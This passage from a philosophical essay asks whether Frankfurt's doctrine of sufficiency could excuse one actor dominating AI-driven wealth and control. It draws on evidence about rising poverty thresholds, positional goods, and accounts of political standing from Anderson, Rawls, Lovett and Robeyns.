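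Combining these methods would make the threshold harder to manipulate than using any one alone. Davies treats subjective and objective standards as separate requirements, so people who can exercise autonomy need both autonomy and a life they find tolerable. An actor could not meet both standards by persuading sick people to be content or by keeping people healthy but miserable. The public could decide what each standard includes, and independent statisticians could measure whether it is met.

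The World Bank also divides the work of setting its poverty line among countries, and says the line reflects their own assessments of what it means to be poor. It takes the median of 23 countries' lines, so no single government can move the result far by changing its own. Our World in Data reports that several low-income countries recently raised their lines, which pushed up the international one. If one actor provided for the whole world and set the only line, there would be no others to compare it with.

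## Does the threshold move as everyone gets richer?

Scott Alexander calculated that 1% of a hundredfold larger economy would keep everyone as well off as they are today. That share would be enough only if people in the richer world need no more than people need now. If what counts as enough rises with general wealth, a dominant AI actor would have to hand over more than 1%, perhaps much more.

A shifting baseline is a change in what counts as enough, caused by what the people around someone have or are used to. Taking part in ordinary life may become more expensive, people may get used to comfort and compare themselves with neighbours who have more, or growth may raise the price of things nobody can make more of, such as land by the sea. Writers often treat these causes as one, but they raise the threshold by different amounts, and Frankfurt has a good answer to only one of them.

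### The price of taking part

In Book V of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith considered which goods to class as necessaries for tax purposes. He included whatever keeps people alive and whatever custom makes it shameful for respectable people, even of the lowest rank, to go without. He supposed that the Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without linen, but by his own time a day-labourer in most of Europe would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. Leather shoes were a necessary for the poorest men and women in England, for only the men in Scotland, and for neither in France. A Frenchwoman without leather shoes could therefore come to lack a necessary by moving to England, even though she owned no less than before.

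*Poor, Relatively Speaking* (Sen, 1983) uses Smith's example to distinguish having less than other people from having absolutely less because one has fallen behind them. A man without shoes in eighteenth-century England has less than his neighbours, and as a result he can't go out without shame. Sen calls this an absolute lack of capability caused by a relative lack of income. The man needs to be free of shame, not just less ashamed than his neighbours, and everyone can be free of shame at the same time.

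Having less than others isn't enough to make someone poor in this sense. Sen says it would be absurd to call a person poor because he could buy only one Cadillac a day when others could buy two. But someone rich by the standards of another time or place can still be poor if the community around her demands more than she can afford. Peacock calls such people the "affluent poor" and argues that Sen's view logically allows for them. A world of universal abundance could have many of them, since everyone in it would be rich only by the standards of the 2020s.

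Other people's wealth can raise the cost of ordinary life even for a family that feels no shame at having less than its neighbours. Fisher (1995), in *Is There Such a Thing as an Absolute Poverty Line Over Time*, describes how public transport got worse when most American families bought cars and moved to the suburbs. Poor people then had to buy cars or hire taxis to reach places where buses used to take them. Building codes that required indoor plumbing also made the cheapest housing more expensive.

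AI could raise the threshold in a similar way. If banks, clinics and courts came to deal only with people's AI agents, anyone without an agent would be shut out. A rich economy could easily give everyone a basic agent, so the higher threshold would still be within reach.

These costs depend mainly on what ordinary people have. The shirt became a necessity because day-labourers wore one, and it would have been no more necessary if the king had owned more of them.

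### How fast estimates of need have risen

Fisher collected estimates of the least a family needs, covering four countries and most of the twentieth century, to find their income elasticity. This is the percentage by which the estimate rises, after allowing for inflation, when the general population's income rises by 1%. It is 0 if the threshold stays fixed and 1 if the threshold keeps pace with income.

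| Estimates | Period | Rise for each 1% rise in general income |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' minimum budgets, United States | 1905–1960 | 0.75% |
| Public's answers to Gallup, United States | Four decades from 1946 | 0.6% to 1.0% |
| Public's answers to Morgan Gallup, Australia | 1950–1988 | 0.53% to 0.85% |
| Two poverty standards, Britain | 1924–1992 | Roughly 1% |

The American experts listed the goods a family of a given size would need and added up their cost. They meant these budgets as absolute standards, each based on what seemed necessary at the time, yet later budgets were higher. A minimum budget from 1908 included no electricity or public transport, while one from 1960 included modest amounts of both. The government statistician Mollie Orshansky set a poverty threshold for 1963 that was about equal to an income that in 1923 had represented "the attainment of the highest class of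 wage-earners".

Even people who set out to draw a low poverty line draw it higher than their predecessors did. In 1992, a Canadian conservative named Sarlo proposed a line 42% below the one then in general use, but it was still 73% higher in real terms than one of the minimum budgets from 1926.

Gallup instead asked the public for the smallest amount a family of four needed each week "to get along in this community". The answers were higher than the official poverty line, so they measure a more generous standard than poverty. Vaughan, in *Exploring the Use of the Public's Views to Set Income Poverty Thresholds*, used further Gallup surveys from 1989 to find out what income people associated with poverty itself. He then applied the ratio between the two answers to the whole period since the war. This gives a series of poverty lines based on public opinion, but it assumes that the ratio was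 always the same as in 1989.

The evidence strongly suggests that the threshold rises with income, but the exact elasticity is much less certain. Estimates from the same Gallup question range from 0.6 to 1.0, partly because analysts measured general income in different ways. A person may name a higher sum than her mother did because she now needs a car, because her rent is higher, or because she has grown used to more comforts, and the surveys don't show which. They also come from a period in which incomes grew a few times over and most people shared in the growth, so they may be a poor guide to a hundredfold rise that went mostly to the owners of machines.

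Official poverty lines can also stay the same when public opinion about what counts as poor changes. In 1968 and 1969, a committee of American officials considered raising the poverty thresholds in real terms but decided against it. Fisher reports from its records that the main objection was the number of people who would then count as poor. The Johnson administration was boasting that poverty had fallen by 5.6 million people in three years, and the higher thresholds would have added 2.8 million back to the count. A company or state that claimed to have given everyone enough would have the same reason not to raise its threshold.

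### A hundredfold rise in income

Suppose the threshold starts at half of mean income and has an elasticity of e. If mean income grows g-fold, the threshold becomes gᵉ times as high, and the share of the new mean that each person needs is

share = 0.5 × gᵉ ÷ g = 0.5 × gᵉ⁻¹

This is also the share of all income that it would take to bring everyone exactly to the threshold.

| Elasticity | Threshold after 100-fold growth, compared with today's | Share of mean income needed after 100-fold growth | Share needed after million-fold growth |
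|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The same | 0.5% | 0.00005% |
| 0.6 | About 16 times as high | About 8% | About 0.2% |
| 0.75 | About 32 times as high | About 16% | About 1.6% |
| 0.9 | About 63 times as high | About 32% | About 13% |
| 1 | 100 times as high | 50% | 50% |

With an elasticity of 0.6, at the bottom of the American survey range, people would need sixteen times as much as they need now, and a dominant actor could still keep 92% of everything after meeting their needs. With any elasticity below one, it could eventually keep nearly everything as growth continued. The doctrine of sufficiency becomes a demand about relative shares only if the elasticity is near one, because the share of total income that people need then stays about the same however rich the world becomes.

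Even if the elasticity were one, a single actor could take half of the world's income while eight billion people lived at the threshold.

It also matters whether the threshold follows mean or median income. The example uses the mean, which a single vast fortune can pull up. Many poverty researchers instead count someone as poor if she has less than 60% of the median, the income of the person in the middle. If a dominant actor paid everyone else the same amount, that amount would be the median, so nobody would count as poor, however small the payment was.

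The customs Smith describes depend more on median income than on the mean. Suppose ordinary people start near the mean and become ten times richer while the mean grows 100-fold. If the threshold keeps pace with ordinary incomes, it also rises tenfold, which takes it from 50% of the old mean to 5% of the new one. People therefore have a weaker claim based on the cost of taking part in society when most of the gains go to one actor than when everybody shares them.

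### Getting used to more

Frankfurt defines enough in terms of contentment, so it matters whether people stay content as others get richer. In *Does Economic Growth Improve the Human Lot?* (1974), the economist Richard Easterlin found that richer Americans surveyed at any one time said they were happier than poorer ones did. But average happiness showed no clear rise between 1946 and 1970, although average income grew considerably. One explanation of this pattern, known as the Easterlin paradox, is that people judge their income against what others have. Another is that they get used to each gain and soon want the next.

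Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged the paradox in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being* (2008), using surveys from many more countries. They found that people in richer countries are clearly more satisfied with their lives, and that a given percentage difference in income is associated with about the same difference in satisfaction between countries as within a country. Satisfaction had also risen with growth in much of Europe, though not in the United States. Easterlin replied that such findings confuse short booms and slumps with long-term growth, and that the link disappears over decades.

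A simple formula shows what their dispute means for the threshold. Let y be a person's income, m the mean income around her, and S her satisfaction:

S = a × log y − b × log m

The logarithm means that each doubling of income counts the same. The number a measures how much she gains from her own income, and b measures how much she loses when others get richer. To stay equally satisfied as m rises, she needs her income to grow in proportion to m raised to the power b/a, so the elasticity of her required income with respect to m is b/a.

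Comparing rich and poor people in one place measures a, because m is the same for all of them. Following a whole country as everyone gets richer measures a − b. If Easterlin is right that growth brings no lasting gain, b equals a and the elasticity is one. If the gain from growth is as large as the difference between richer and poorer neighbours, as Stevenson and Wolfers report, b and the elasticity are both close to zero.

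Larger studies since then have mostly compared people within one country. In 2010, Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton analysed more than 450,000 American survey responses and found that day-to-day happiness stopped rising above about $75,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth sent prompts to the phones of 33,391 working Americans at random moments, and in 2021 he reported that happiness went on rising well past that point. He, Kahneman and Barbara Mellers reanalysed the data and concluded in 2023 that happiness levels off only for the unhappiest fifth or so of people, at about $100,000.

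These findings make it doubtful that money stops helping beyond some modest income. But they don't settle how much people would need if everyone were richer. Someone who earns $200,000 in America today also has more than most of her neighbours, and the studies don't show how much of the benefit comes from the income itself and how much comes from being richer than other people.

Lotteries provide better evidence about adaptation, since chance decides who wins. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after the draw. They reported in 2020 that people who had won large prizes were still more satisfied with their lives than comparable players who hadn't, so the winners had not fully adapted to the money. However, they had also become richer relative to their neighbours, which can't happen for everyone when the whole world gets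 richer.

People may also change whom they compare themselves with, as Stratechery suggests they did once social media showed them strangers on private jets. If people come to compare themselves with a dominant AI actor, their own growing wealth will do little to close the gap.

### Things that growth cannot multiply

The economist Fred Hirsch argued in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) that some goods don't become more plentiful as a society gets richer. One person in a crowd can see better by standing on tiptoe, but if everyone does it, nobody sees better and everyone is less comfortable. Hirsch called such things positional goods because their value to one person depends on how much others have. Amartya Sen borrows the example of a quiet beach. A visitor who wants an empty beach may not care about knowing more than other people for its own sake, but she can have the beach to herself only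 if she knows about it and they don't.

Some of these goods, such as coastline, are scarce only because nature or planning rules limit them, and engineers might build more. Others are scarce by definition. Only one side in a lawsuit can have the better lawyer, and giving both sides an AI lawyer twice as good doesn't change their chances of winning. Influence over how a society is run is positional in the same way.

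Whether automation makes scarce things more expensive is less obvious than it looks. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, models an economy with an automated good, a good in fixed supply such as land, and a general resource that people can either consume or use to make the automated good. The total rent paid for the fixed good is

pS = (β/γ)(M − qX)

Here p is the price of the fixed good and S is how much of it exists. M is the total amount of the general resource, and qX is the part used to make automated goods. The ratio β/γ reflects how much people care about the fixed good compared with consuming the resource directly.

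Suppose people care about both equally, so the ratio is 1, and M is 100. If making automated goods takes 60 units, the rent is 40. If better machines can satisfy people using only 10 units, the rent rises to 90. The same land now costs more than twice as much because people have 50 more units left over and use some of them to bid for it.

But people may also consume far more goods when they are cheap. If the machines become six times as efficient and people want six times as many goods, production still takes 60 units and the rent stays at 40. If people want more than six times as many, the rent falls. Song shows that the result depends on how quickly people lose interest in additional automated goods. In the model, the rent rises only if real spending on automated goods falls.

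This is theory, and the paper's simulations use invented economies. Song relied heavily on generative AI for the algebra and the writing, and says the human authors still have to check every proof by hand. The formula is simple enough to follow from the budgets, but it assumes that producers compete and that nobody can build more of the fixed good. The model leaves out competition for status, which would make people bid for land even if they had no use for it. It also leaves out the control that owners get from an asset apart from the rent.

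The model is most useful for working out who gets the scarce goods. Once people's consumption of automated goods has settled, each person's share of the fixed good is a weighted average of her share of the remaining purchasing power and her share of the fixed asset. If everyone becomes a hundred times richer and these shares stay the same, she gets exactly as much land as before. For scarce goods, then, the amount she has matters less than how it compares with what others have.

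Things in fixed supply could change the elasticity example a good deal. Suppose today's threshold is half of mean income, with 40% of the mean going to things machines can make and 10% to a home in a decent place and other scarce things, whose price keeps pace with mean income. After 100-fold growth, the things machines can make cost only 0.4% of the mean, but the scarce things still cost 10%. The threshold is then 10.4% of the mean, close to the 8% that an elasticity of 0.6 gives. After million-fold growth, the threshold is still just over 10% of the mean, whereas an elasticity of 0.6 gives 0.2%.

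A twentieth-century figure of around 0.6 is therefore compatible with a future in which meeting everyone's needs costs almost nothing, and also with one in which people have a permanent claim to a tenth of everything because some of the things they need don't become more plentiful.

Some things in limited supply would not stay expensive. In Song's model, a fixed stock of computers can lose nearly all its scarcity value if AI makes each machine do more and more work, though a hard limit on their total output keeps that value high. Society could also take some scarce goods off the market. Song considers giving each person points that can be spent on a public good, such as beach days, but can't be sold. The dominant actor then couldn't use its money to outbid other people. The drawback is that someone who burns easily can't sell her points to someone who loves the sea.

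### Envy and need

Frankfurt would probably reply that envying what others have is different from needing it, which fits his argument that caring about what others have is alienating. First Things' *Alienating Equality* adds that caring about this is either envy already or makes envy more likely.

This answers the evidence about comparison quite well. If people become less satisfied merely because others have more, a defender of the doctrine can say that their feelings have changed but not their needs. People who get used to luxury are a slightly different case, since they may envy nobody. But if nobody's income falls, getting used to luxury means only that each gain brings less pleasure than people hoped, and someone bored with her tenth holiday of the year can't reasonably blame her boredom on having too little money.

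Smith's labourer may not want his neighbour's shirt, but he can't look for work without one of his own. The family had to buy a car to get to the shops after the bus stopped running. A woman who loses a flat near her elderly mother to a richer buyer would have got it if she'd had more money. These difficulties don't come from envy, and by Frankfurt's own test, all of these people can reasonably blame them on having too little.

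Frankfurt can accept this and keep the doctrine, since a threshold that rises is still a threshold. He had already conceded that someone who has to compete for certain advantages must consider how much her competitors have. But it becomes harder to claim that AI wealth would easily lift everyone above the threshold. It probably still would for goods that machines can make, but whether it would let someone afford the flat depends on how much richer the other buyers have become.

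New Rambler Review's *Why Equality Matters* argues that what counts as enough is relative, and that this is a deep problem for sufficiency as a rival to equality. The evidence on elasticity supports this only in part. If people's needs rise more slowly than income, the share of income they require keeps shrinking, which no egalitarian would accept as equality. The criticism seems right for goods in fixed supply.

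### Settling for too little

People can also come to want less than they should because they have adjusted their wants to what they can get. Philosophers call these adaptive preferences. Frankfurt concedes that contentment can come from a "slavish character", so a contented person may not have enough.

According to a review in the New Rambler Review, people sometimes lower their hopes because they think they can't get more or don't deserve it. Frankfurt accepts this but doubts it does much damage to his view. He holds that if someone wants less than she might reasonably have wanted, less is enough for her. The reviewer asks why contentment should be the main aim of distribution if hardship and advertising can change it so easily.

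Frankfurt is right about some of these people. A man who gives up a fortune to live in a monastery has adapted his wants to his circumstances, and he doesn't need help. But he knew what he was giving up and could have kept it. A servant who has never met anyone like herself who had a free afternoon may be just as content, but her contentment is much weaker evidence of what she needs.

The same doubt arises if the dominant actor is stingy. Suppose it pays everyone $30,000 a year from an economy that could pay each of them $1 million. Custom wouldn't require anyone to spend more than $30,000, because nobody else would be spending more. Neighbours would have no reason to envy each other, and in a survey most of them might well say they could get along on less. The same influences that raise the threshold when people share in growth would keep it low here.

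Sen raises a similar objection to purely relative measures of poverty. During the Dutch "hunger winter" of 1944–45, starvation was so widespread that it might not have shown up in a measure of relative poverty. Standards fixed in the past can mislead too. By the standard used in York in 1936, 31% of working-class people there were poor that year, but fewer than 3% were in 1951. The Labour Party had already told voters in 1950 that "destitution has been banished". The sociologist Peter Townsend then used a higher poverty line and found that one in seven Britons was poor in 1960.

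Sen fixes the abilities that people should have, such as being well fed and able to go out without shame, and lets the amount of money needed vary with what those abilities cost. This standard would count starvation as poverty even when everyone is starving, and it would also count the labourer's lack of a shirt. It would work less well for people on $30,000 who are healthy, respected and unaware of what the machines could give them. They might still be content if they knew, because the rest of the million might buy nothing they cared about. But to judge that, they would need to know what the economy is able to produce, which they couldn't learn by comparing themselves with their neighbours.

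## Does having enough include political standing?

A woman could own a fine house, stay healthy to 150 and never run short of money, yet lack political standing, meaning a recognised and effective share in making, contesting and changing the rules she lives under. If nobody has enough without political standing, then making everyone rich doesn't give everyone enough, and the defence of a dominant AI actor fails because it assumes that everyone has enough. Frankfurt can avoid this problem by limiting his doctrine to money. But anyone who uses the doctrine to excuse unequal control is applying it to more than money, and has to say how much control is enough.

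### What an equal citizen needs

In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued against luck egalitarians, who want society to compensate people for bad luck they didn't choose. She thinks egalitarian movements fought instead to end relationships in which some people dominate, exploit or demean others, and to settle common questions by open discussion among equals.

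On her view, citizens owe one another the capabilities they need to escape oppression and function as equal citizens of a democracy. Escaping oppression isn't enough. A well-paid executive whose firm never promotes women to the top is hardly oppressed, but she doesn't have equal standing with the men she works with. People can have this kind of complaint however prosperous they are.

Anderson considers people in three roles. As human beings, they need food, shelter and medical care, and the knowledge and self-confidence to think for themselves. As participants in the economy, they need education, a free choice of occupation, access to the means of production and fair value for their work. As citizens, they need the vote and free speech. They also need parks, transport and telecommunications, and the ability to appear in public without shame.

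For most of these things, Anderson asks only for enough. An American needs to read English to stand as an equal, but doesn't need a second language or a doctorate in literature. Votes are an exception, because every citizen is entitled to the same number. Once everyone has the freedoms of an equal citizen, Anderson finds further income gaps much less troubling, though she thinks whether they are acceptable depends partly on how easily the rich can turn money into status or influence over elections. She is therefore close to Frankfurt on money, and differs from him mainly in what she thinks people need enough of.

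On Anderson's view, people could not sell their political standing, even in a very rich world. Suppose a dominant actor offered everyone $10 million to give up the vote for good, and everyone accepted. Anderson would treat the contracts as void, because other people's duty to respect a person's dignity doesn't depend on what that person wants. She also holds that "private satisfactions cannot make up for public oppression", so a generous income would be the wrong kind of remedy for that oppression.

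The other feature is the importance of work. Anderson calls unemployment insurance a poor substitute for a job because taking part in production is central to living as an equal. If machines did everything, nearly everyone would lose that role. This loss may matter less than it seems, since retired people are full citizens now, and where almost nobody works, having no job wouldn't mark anyone as inferior. But the few people who still directed the machines would have a role in production that others lacked.

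Martha Nussbaum reaches a similar conclusion from her list of central capabilities. Besides bodily and material items, the list includes political control over one's environment, meaning the ability to participate effectively in the political choices that govern one's life. Nussbaum doesn't let a surplus of one capability make up for a lack of another, so excellent housing can't compensate for having no political say. In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), she adds that an adequate house need not be as good as anyone else's, but that political liberties are adequate only if they are equal, because giving someone half a vote publicly marks her as worth less than other people.

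### Why Rawls rejected welfare-state capitalism

John Rawls distinguished a liberty from its worth to the person who has it. Two people may be equally free to run for parliament, but the freedom is worth more to the one who can pay for a campaign. Rawls accepted such differences for most liberties, within the limits his principles set on inequality. But he wanted political liberties to have a guaranteed "fair value", meaning that people who are equally able and motivated should have roughly the same chance of influencing policy and holding office, whatever their class.

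Rawls explained the exception in *Political Liberalism* (1993) by pointing out that the political process has limited space. People with more money can combine to push out those with less, even if nobody is poor.

In *Justice as Fairness* (2001), Rawls compared five kinds of economic system. Under welfare-state capitalism, everyone gets a decent minimum, but a small class may own nearly all the means of production. He rejected this system partly because a few people then control the economy and, through it, much of political life. He favoured a property-owning democracy, which spreads capital and skills widely from the start instead of topping up incomes afterwards.

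Huang and Manning, in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, apply this to automation. In one future they describe, people live on a basic income and hope nobody reduces it. In the other, people have AI tools, computing power and shares in AI assets before machines take over most work, so some can run small businesses through AI agents. Huang and Manning say Rawls ranked property-owning democracy above every other system he examined, including forms of socialism. That isn't quite right. Rawls rejected a command economy run by a single party, but he thought a democratic socialism could also be just.

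A company that dominated AI and paid everyone a generous income would create an extreme form of welfare-state capitalism, and a state that did the same would create something like a one-party command economy. Rawls would object to both. Raising the guaranteed income from $30,000 to $1 million a year wouldn't answer his objection, because the same few people would still control the economy.

### One actor with 101 votes

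Suppose a hundred citizens have one vote each and a single actor has 101. The actor wins every vote, even when all the citizens oppose it. If everyone's votes are doubled, the citizens have 200 between them and the actor has 202, so the actor still wins every vote.

In general, let n citizens hold v votes each, and let the actor hold a. The actor can win alone whenever

a > nv

A loaf of bread feeds someone regardless of how many loaves her neighbour has, but however many votes she has, she has no influence if another party holds more than everyone else combined. Multiplying everyone's votes by the same number doesn't change this.

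The votes stand for any power to decide what happens, such as the power to instruct AI systems that run an army. In the next table, each citizen has one vote and the actor's number of votes varies. The last column gives the chance that a given citizen's vote decides the result if everyone else, including the actor, votes by tossing a coin.

| Votes held by the actor | Citizens it needs on its side to win | Chance that a given citizen's vote is decisive |
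|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | About 8% |
| 11 | 45 | About 4% |
| 51 | 25 | About 1 in 10 million |
| 99 | 1 | Practically zero |
| 101 | 0 | Zero |

One vote each is not enough. If it were, all five rows would be equally acceptable, but a citizen's vote in the bottom row can never affect anything.

Enough influence need not mean equal influence, though. Bengtson and Nielsen, in *Having enough of a say* (2025), distinguish the view that everyone should have an equal say from the view that everyone should have enough of a say, which sets an absolute standard. Such a standard can still limit inequality. If a 4% chance of being decisive is enough, the actor may have 11 votes but not 51. Many democracies already tolerate some unequal influence. A British voter in a closely contested constituency is much more likely to affect the result than one in a safe seat, and few people in safe seats feel like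 second-class citizens.

Political standing also requires recognition, which inequality can damage while barely affecting the results of votes. Axelsen and Nielsen, who define enough as freedom from duress, imagine a society in which ordinary people have one vote each and aristocrats have two. They argue that this could leave ordinary people with too little status, self-respect and influence, and that the problem would be this insufficiency rather than the inequality. If there were a hundred ordinary people and five aristocrats, the aristocrats would have only ten votes and would lose whenever the ordinary people agreed. The harm would come mainly from the law counting each ordinary person for half as much as an aristocrat.

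A sufficientarian who counts political standing among people's needs therefore has a reason to limit inequality of control without becoming an egalitarian. She can keep the negative thesis, because it applies only once everyone has enough, and most people would have too little standing if one actor dominated.

Other philosophers set the threshold by how people treat one another. Relational egalitarianism holds that justice requires people to relate as equals. Bengtson and Nielsen, in *Relational Justice* (2023), develop an alternative on which people must relate as "sufficients". For example, a patient might know far less medicine than her doctor but still be able to question his advice and get a serious answer. Only one of their three versions of this view conflicts with relating as equals, and they recommend combining the egalitarian and sufficientarian ideals. Harting, in *Distributive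 sufficiency, inequality-blindness and disrespectful treatment*, likewise suggests that sufficientarians can answer the charge that they ignore inequality by attending to unequal relationships.

These proposals allow for differences in knowledge, talent and office. They do little to support dominance, because its defender would have to show that people can have a good enough relationship with a party that can override all of them together and that they can't leave the way a patient can leave a doctor.

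### Wealth as power over people who have enough

Lovett (2025), in *Wealth, Power, and Equality*, argues more radically that wealth is itself power over others. A rich person can pay people to do what they want, and so can affect how those people behave and how well their lives go. Lovett also thinks unequal power makes the relationships of king to subject and master to slave objectionable. It follows that a gap in wealth makes the relationship between richer and poorer people objectionable too, though usually much less so.

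Lovett separates this objection from the complaint that money buys political influence. Governments can largely prevent that by banning private donations and restricting lobbying, and money buys much less influence in Sweden than in the United States. But those measures wouldn't stop the rich from hiring people, and neither would giving everyone enough, so he concludes that only complete equality of wealth would remove the objection.

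He considers the reply that power subordinates someone only if it can make her worse off, and that an offer of money can only make her better off. His counterexample is a patient who will die without regular doses of a new medicine. The doctor who invented it will supply it only if the patient becomes his servant. Refusing would leave the patient no worse off than if the doctor had never existed, but the doctor plainly has power over the patient.

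Lovett accepts that people can waive their claim against unequal power, as students do when they enter a classroom. The waiver must be voluntary, and people must have decent alternatives and be able to change their minds. He also thinks a competent and benevolent dictator subordinates the people he rules, even if they are all better off.

His argument relies on people wanting money enough to do things for it, and this may change when nobody needs to sell their labour. Suppose each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's satisfaction. Someone on $50,000 a year would then find an extra $50,000 as tempting as someone on $5 million would find an extra $5 million. If everyone, including the richest, became a hundred times richer, the richest would have about the same power to hire people. That power would grow if the dominant actor's fortune increased faster than everyone else's.

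On the other hand, a person who has enough in Frankfurt's sense has no active interest in getting more money, so even large offers should hardly move her. If universal abundance made people content in this way, it would remove much of the power Lovett describes. The actor would also have little reason to offer people money, since its machines could do the work, though for Lovett the ability to pay people matters whether or not anyone uses it.

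Having enough money wouldn't remove the kind of power the doctor has. If one actor controlled the only source of medicine, computing power or life-extending treatment, people might depend on it however much money they had. That actor could set conditions on supply or refuse to sell.

The medicine case suggests that dependence matters more than the difference in wealth. A billionaire in a distant country could transform my life with a gift, but it is hard to see how he subordinates me if I need nothing from him and have no dealings with him. So Lovett's argument for complete equality of wealth seems too strong. It works much better against concentrated control over things people can't do without, and if AI did all the work, almost everything people need would come from AI.

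He also allows that power is weaker when using it carries a penalty. An elected politician who harms voters can lose office, so she has less power over them than it seems. Anyone who could prevail over everyone else combined would face no such penalty.

Lovett rejects lowering everyone's welfare to make it equal. But he thinks reducing a rich man's fortune can help other people even if none of it goes to them, because the rich man then has less power over them. This gives egalitarians an answer to Crisp, who wanted every improvement to benefit somebody. The argument still wouldn't justify wrecking the machines if sharing control of them would reduce the owner's power with less loss.

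### A share of profits or a ceiling on wealth

Writing in Mint in November 2026, the economist Kaushik Basu says he thinks AI has overtaken the old debate about whether to worry about inequality or only about poverty. He calls the position most mainstream economists took, worrying only about poverty, "no longer tenable". According to figures he cites from the *World Inequality Report 2026*, the richest 0.001% of people own three times as much as the poorer half of humanity. He expects robots to concentrate wealth further, and thinks a few technology billionaires are already gaining political influence through their sway over social media and news.

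Basu proposes going beyond a universal basic income to a universal basic share, which would give ordinary people part of the profits of the world economy. If one country acted alone, investors might move their money abroad, so he wants an international agreement like those on trade and labour standards.

A share of profits doesn't by itself give people any control. Suppose one company earned $1,000 trillion a year and had to divide half of it equally among 8.3 billion people. Each would get about $60,000, but the company's owner would keep the other $500 trillion and still decide what the machines did.

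In a June 2026 article for The Korea Times, Basu had described the universal basic share differently, as a limit on how much of the world's wealth any individual or small group may hold. This version fits his political argument much better. He also gave an example there of people with plenty of money but very little standing when he warned that today's millionaires could join a future underclass if a few thousand people controlled the most capable AI.

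Basu asserts the link between wealth and political influence in short newspaper articles but doesn't measure it. Lovett's comparison of Sweden with the United States suggests that the link depends heavily on law. But rules on donations and campaign spending cover only some of the ways rich people can gain influence. In *Having Too Much* (2017), the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns writes that they can fund parties, gain access to officials, pay for media and research that shape opinion, and threaten to invest elsewhere. She therefore argues that protecting democracy requires a ceiling on wealth itself, a view she named limitarianism.

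Robeyns's other main argument, that surplus wealth could meet urgent needs, would no longer apply if everyone had plenty, but her democratic argument still would. Hickey notes in *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views* that Robeyns designed the ceiling for a world where many people lack enough, and that even a strict negative thesis permits it there. If enough includes political standing, a rich population under a dominant actor still lacks enough, so the negative thesis doesn't rule out a ceiling.

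The level of the ceiling is harder to justify. Robeyns places it where more money would no longer help a person flourish, but the danger to democracy depends on how one fortune compares with others. A billion dollars gives its owner less political power if everybody has a billion. The democratic argument therefore supports a ceiling set relative to other people's wealth, like the limit on the actor's votes. *The Distributive Demands of Relational Egalitarianism* (2024) combines a floor with a ceiling to form a "corridor" within which people's holdings may differ.

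Even a strict cap on wealth could leave control of AI unequal, since people can command AI systems they don't own. Anyone who accepts the democratic argument therefore has to support limiting that control directly too.

### Respect without equality

In "Equality and Respect" (1997), Frankfurt responds to people who think equal standing matters. He argues that a person is entitled to treatment that fits who she is and what is relevant about her. If two people deserve the same treatment, it is because each has the features that call for it, and the equality between them is a by-product.

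Frankfurt illustrates this with Isaiah Berlin's example of dividing a cake among ten people. Berlin thought that only an unequal division needs justification, but Frankfurt thinks an equal one does too. If the person with the cake knows nothing that distinguishes the ten, she has the same reason to give each of them a slice, so unequal slices would be arbitrary. Respect for each person requires her to avoid being arbitrary. If she learns that one of them can't eat wheat, respect may require her to give that person something else.

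Frankfurt thinks being ignored hurts people because others are refusing to acknowledge something real about them. People who are ignored may describe the injury as unequal treatment, but he thinks they would have the same complaint if everyone else were ignored too. This seems right about a patient whose doctor doesn't listen, since she wouldn't feel better if she found out that he listens to nobody.

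AI could make this kind of respect easier to provide on a large scale. Weithman doubted that officials could know citizens well enough to provide it. A dominant actor whose AI systems talked to people every day might know them well enough, although many people would object to being known so well.

It is less clear that Frankfurt's argument lets the actor deny people a say. An adult can form her own judgment about how her society should be run, and that is relevant to whether she should have a say. If two adults don't differ in any way that bears on their right to a say, giving one of them more is arbitrary, for the same reason that dividing the cake unequally would be. The actor would have to point to a relevant difference. It might claim better judgment, but that judgment would belong to its AI systems, and owning them doesn't make the actor wiser.

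### Judging power by its results

Some philosophers value political power only for what it achieves. Richard Arneson, in *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* (2004), argues that people should choose between democracy and autocracy by their results, including how well they protect rights. A vote gives a person some power over her fellow citizens, and Arneson doesn't think anyone has a basic right to power over others. Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Can Relational Egalitarians Supply Both an Account of Justice...* (2025), discuss the opposing view, that people can't fully relate as equals without democracy.

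Arneson's view has some appeal because a single vote has so little effect. If 100 million people voted by coin toss, the chance of casting the deciding vote would be about 1 in 12,500, and it is far smaller in a real election that isn't close. Someone who gave up their vote in exchange for much better government might seem to lose almost nothing.

But citizens together also have the power to remove a government, which is worth far more than any one person's chance of deciding an election. If each of them sells her vote because it is nearly worthless to her, they lose that shared power, though none of them meant to sell it. Someone who cares only about results has to count that loss, because the ability to dismiss bad rulers is one of the main reasons to expect good results from democracy.

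Arneson's approach therefore doesn't favour a dominant actor unless there is evidence that the actor would govern better than the alternatives. Nobody has that evidence, because no such actor has existed. Showing that the actor had made everyone rich wouldn't be enough, because a democracy with the same machines might have done so too.

### Rights, courts and exit

Another proposal is that people have enough standing if they have firm rights, courts that enforce them, and the freedom to leave. Millions of people already live roughly like this. A Canadian engineer working in Germany can't vote in German national elections, but she can sue her landlord, criticise the chancellor and go home. Most people wouldn't say Germany oppresses her.

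Her position is secure partly because other people vote. The courts that protect her belong to a state whose citizens can change its government, and the laws those citizens make for themselves mostly apply to her as well. She can also return to Canada, where she has a vote. If nobody had a vote anywhere, the same legal rights would give her much less security.

The main proposals ask different things of a dominant actor, which could supply some of them without ceasing to be dominant.

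| What people might need | Could one dominant actor provide it? |
|---|---|
| Treatment that responds to each person's circumstances | Yes, if its systems knew people well enough |
| A hearing for complaints, with reasons given in reply | Yes |
| Fair courts for disputes between citizens | Yes |
| Courts that can overrule the actor | Only while it chose to obey them |
| Equal votes | Yes, on the questions it left to citizens |
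| Exit | To places with different rules, but not beyond its reach |
| Good results | Possibly |
| Enough influence to overrule the actor | No |

The actor could let every town elect a council, stay out of most disputes and obey its own courts for decades. Citizens might then have a larger and more equal share in making everyday rules than most people have now, though these rights might not last if citizens had no power to defend them. In the voting example, the actor would still hold its 101 votes but would use them only on a few questions.

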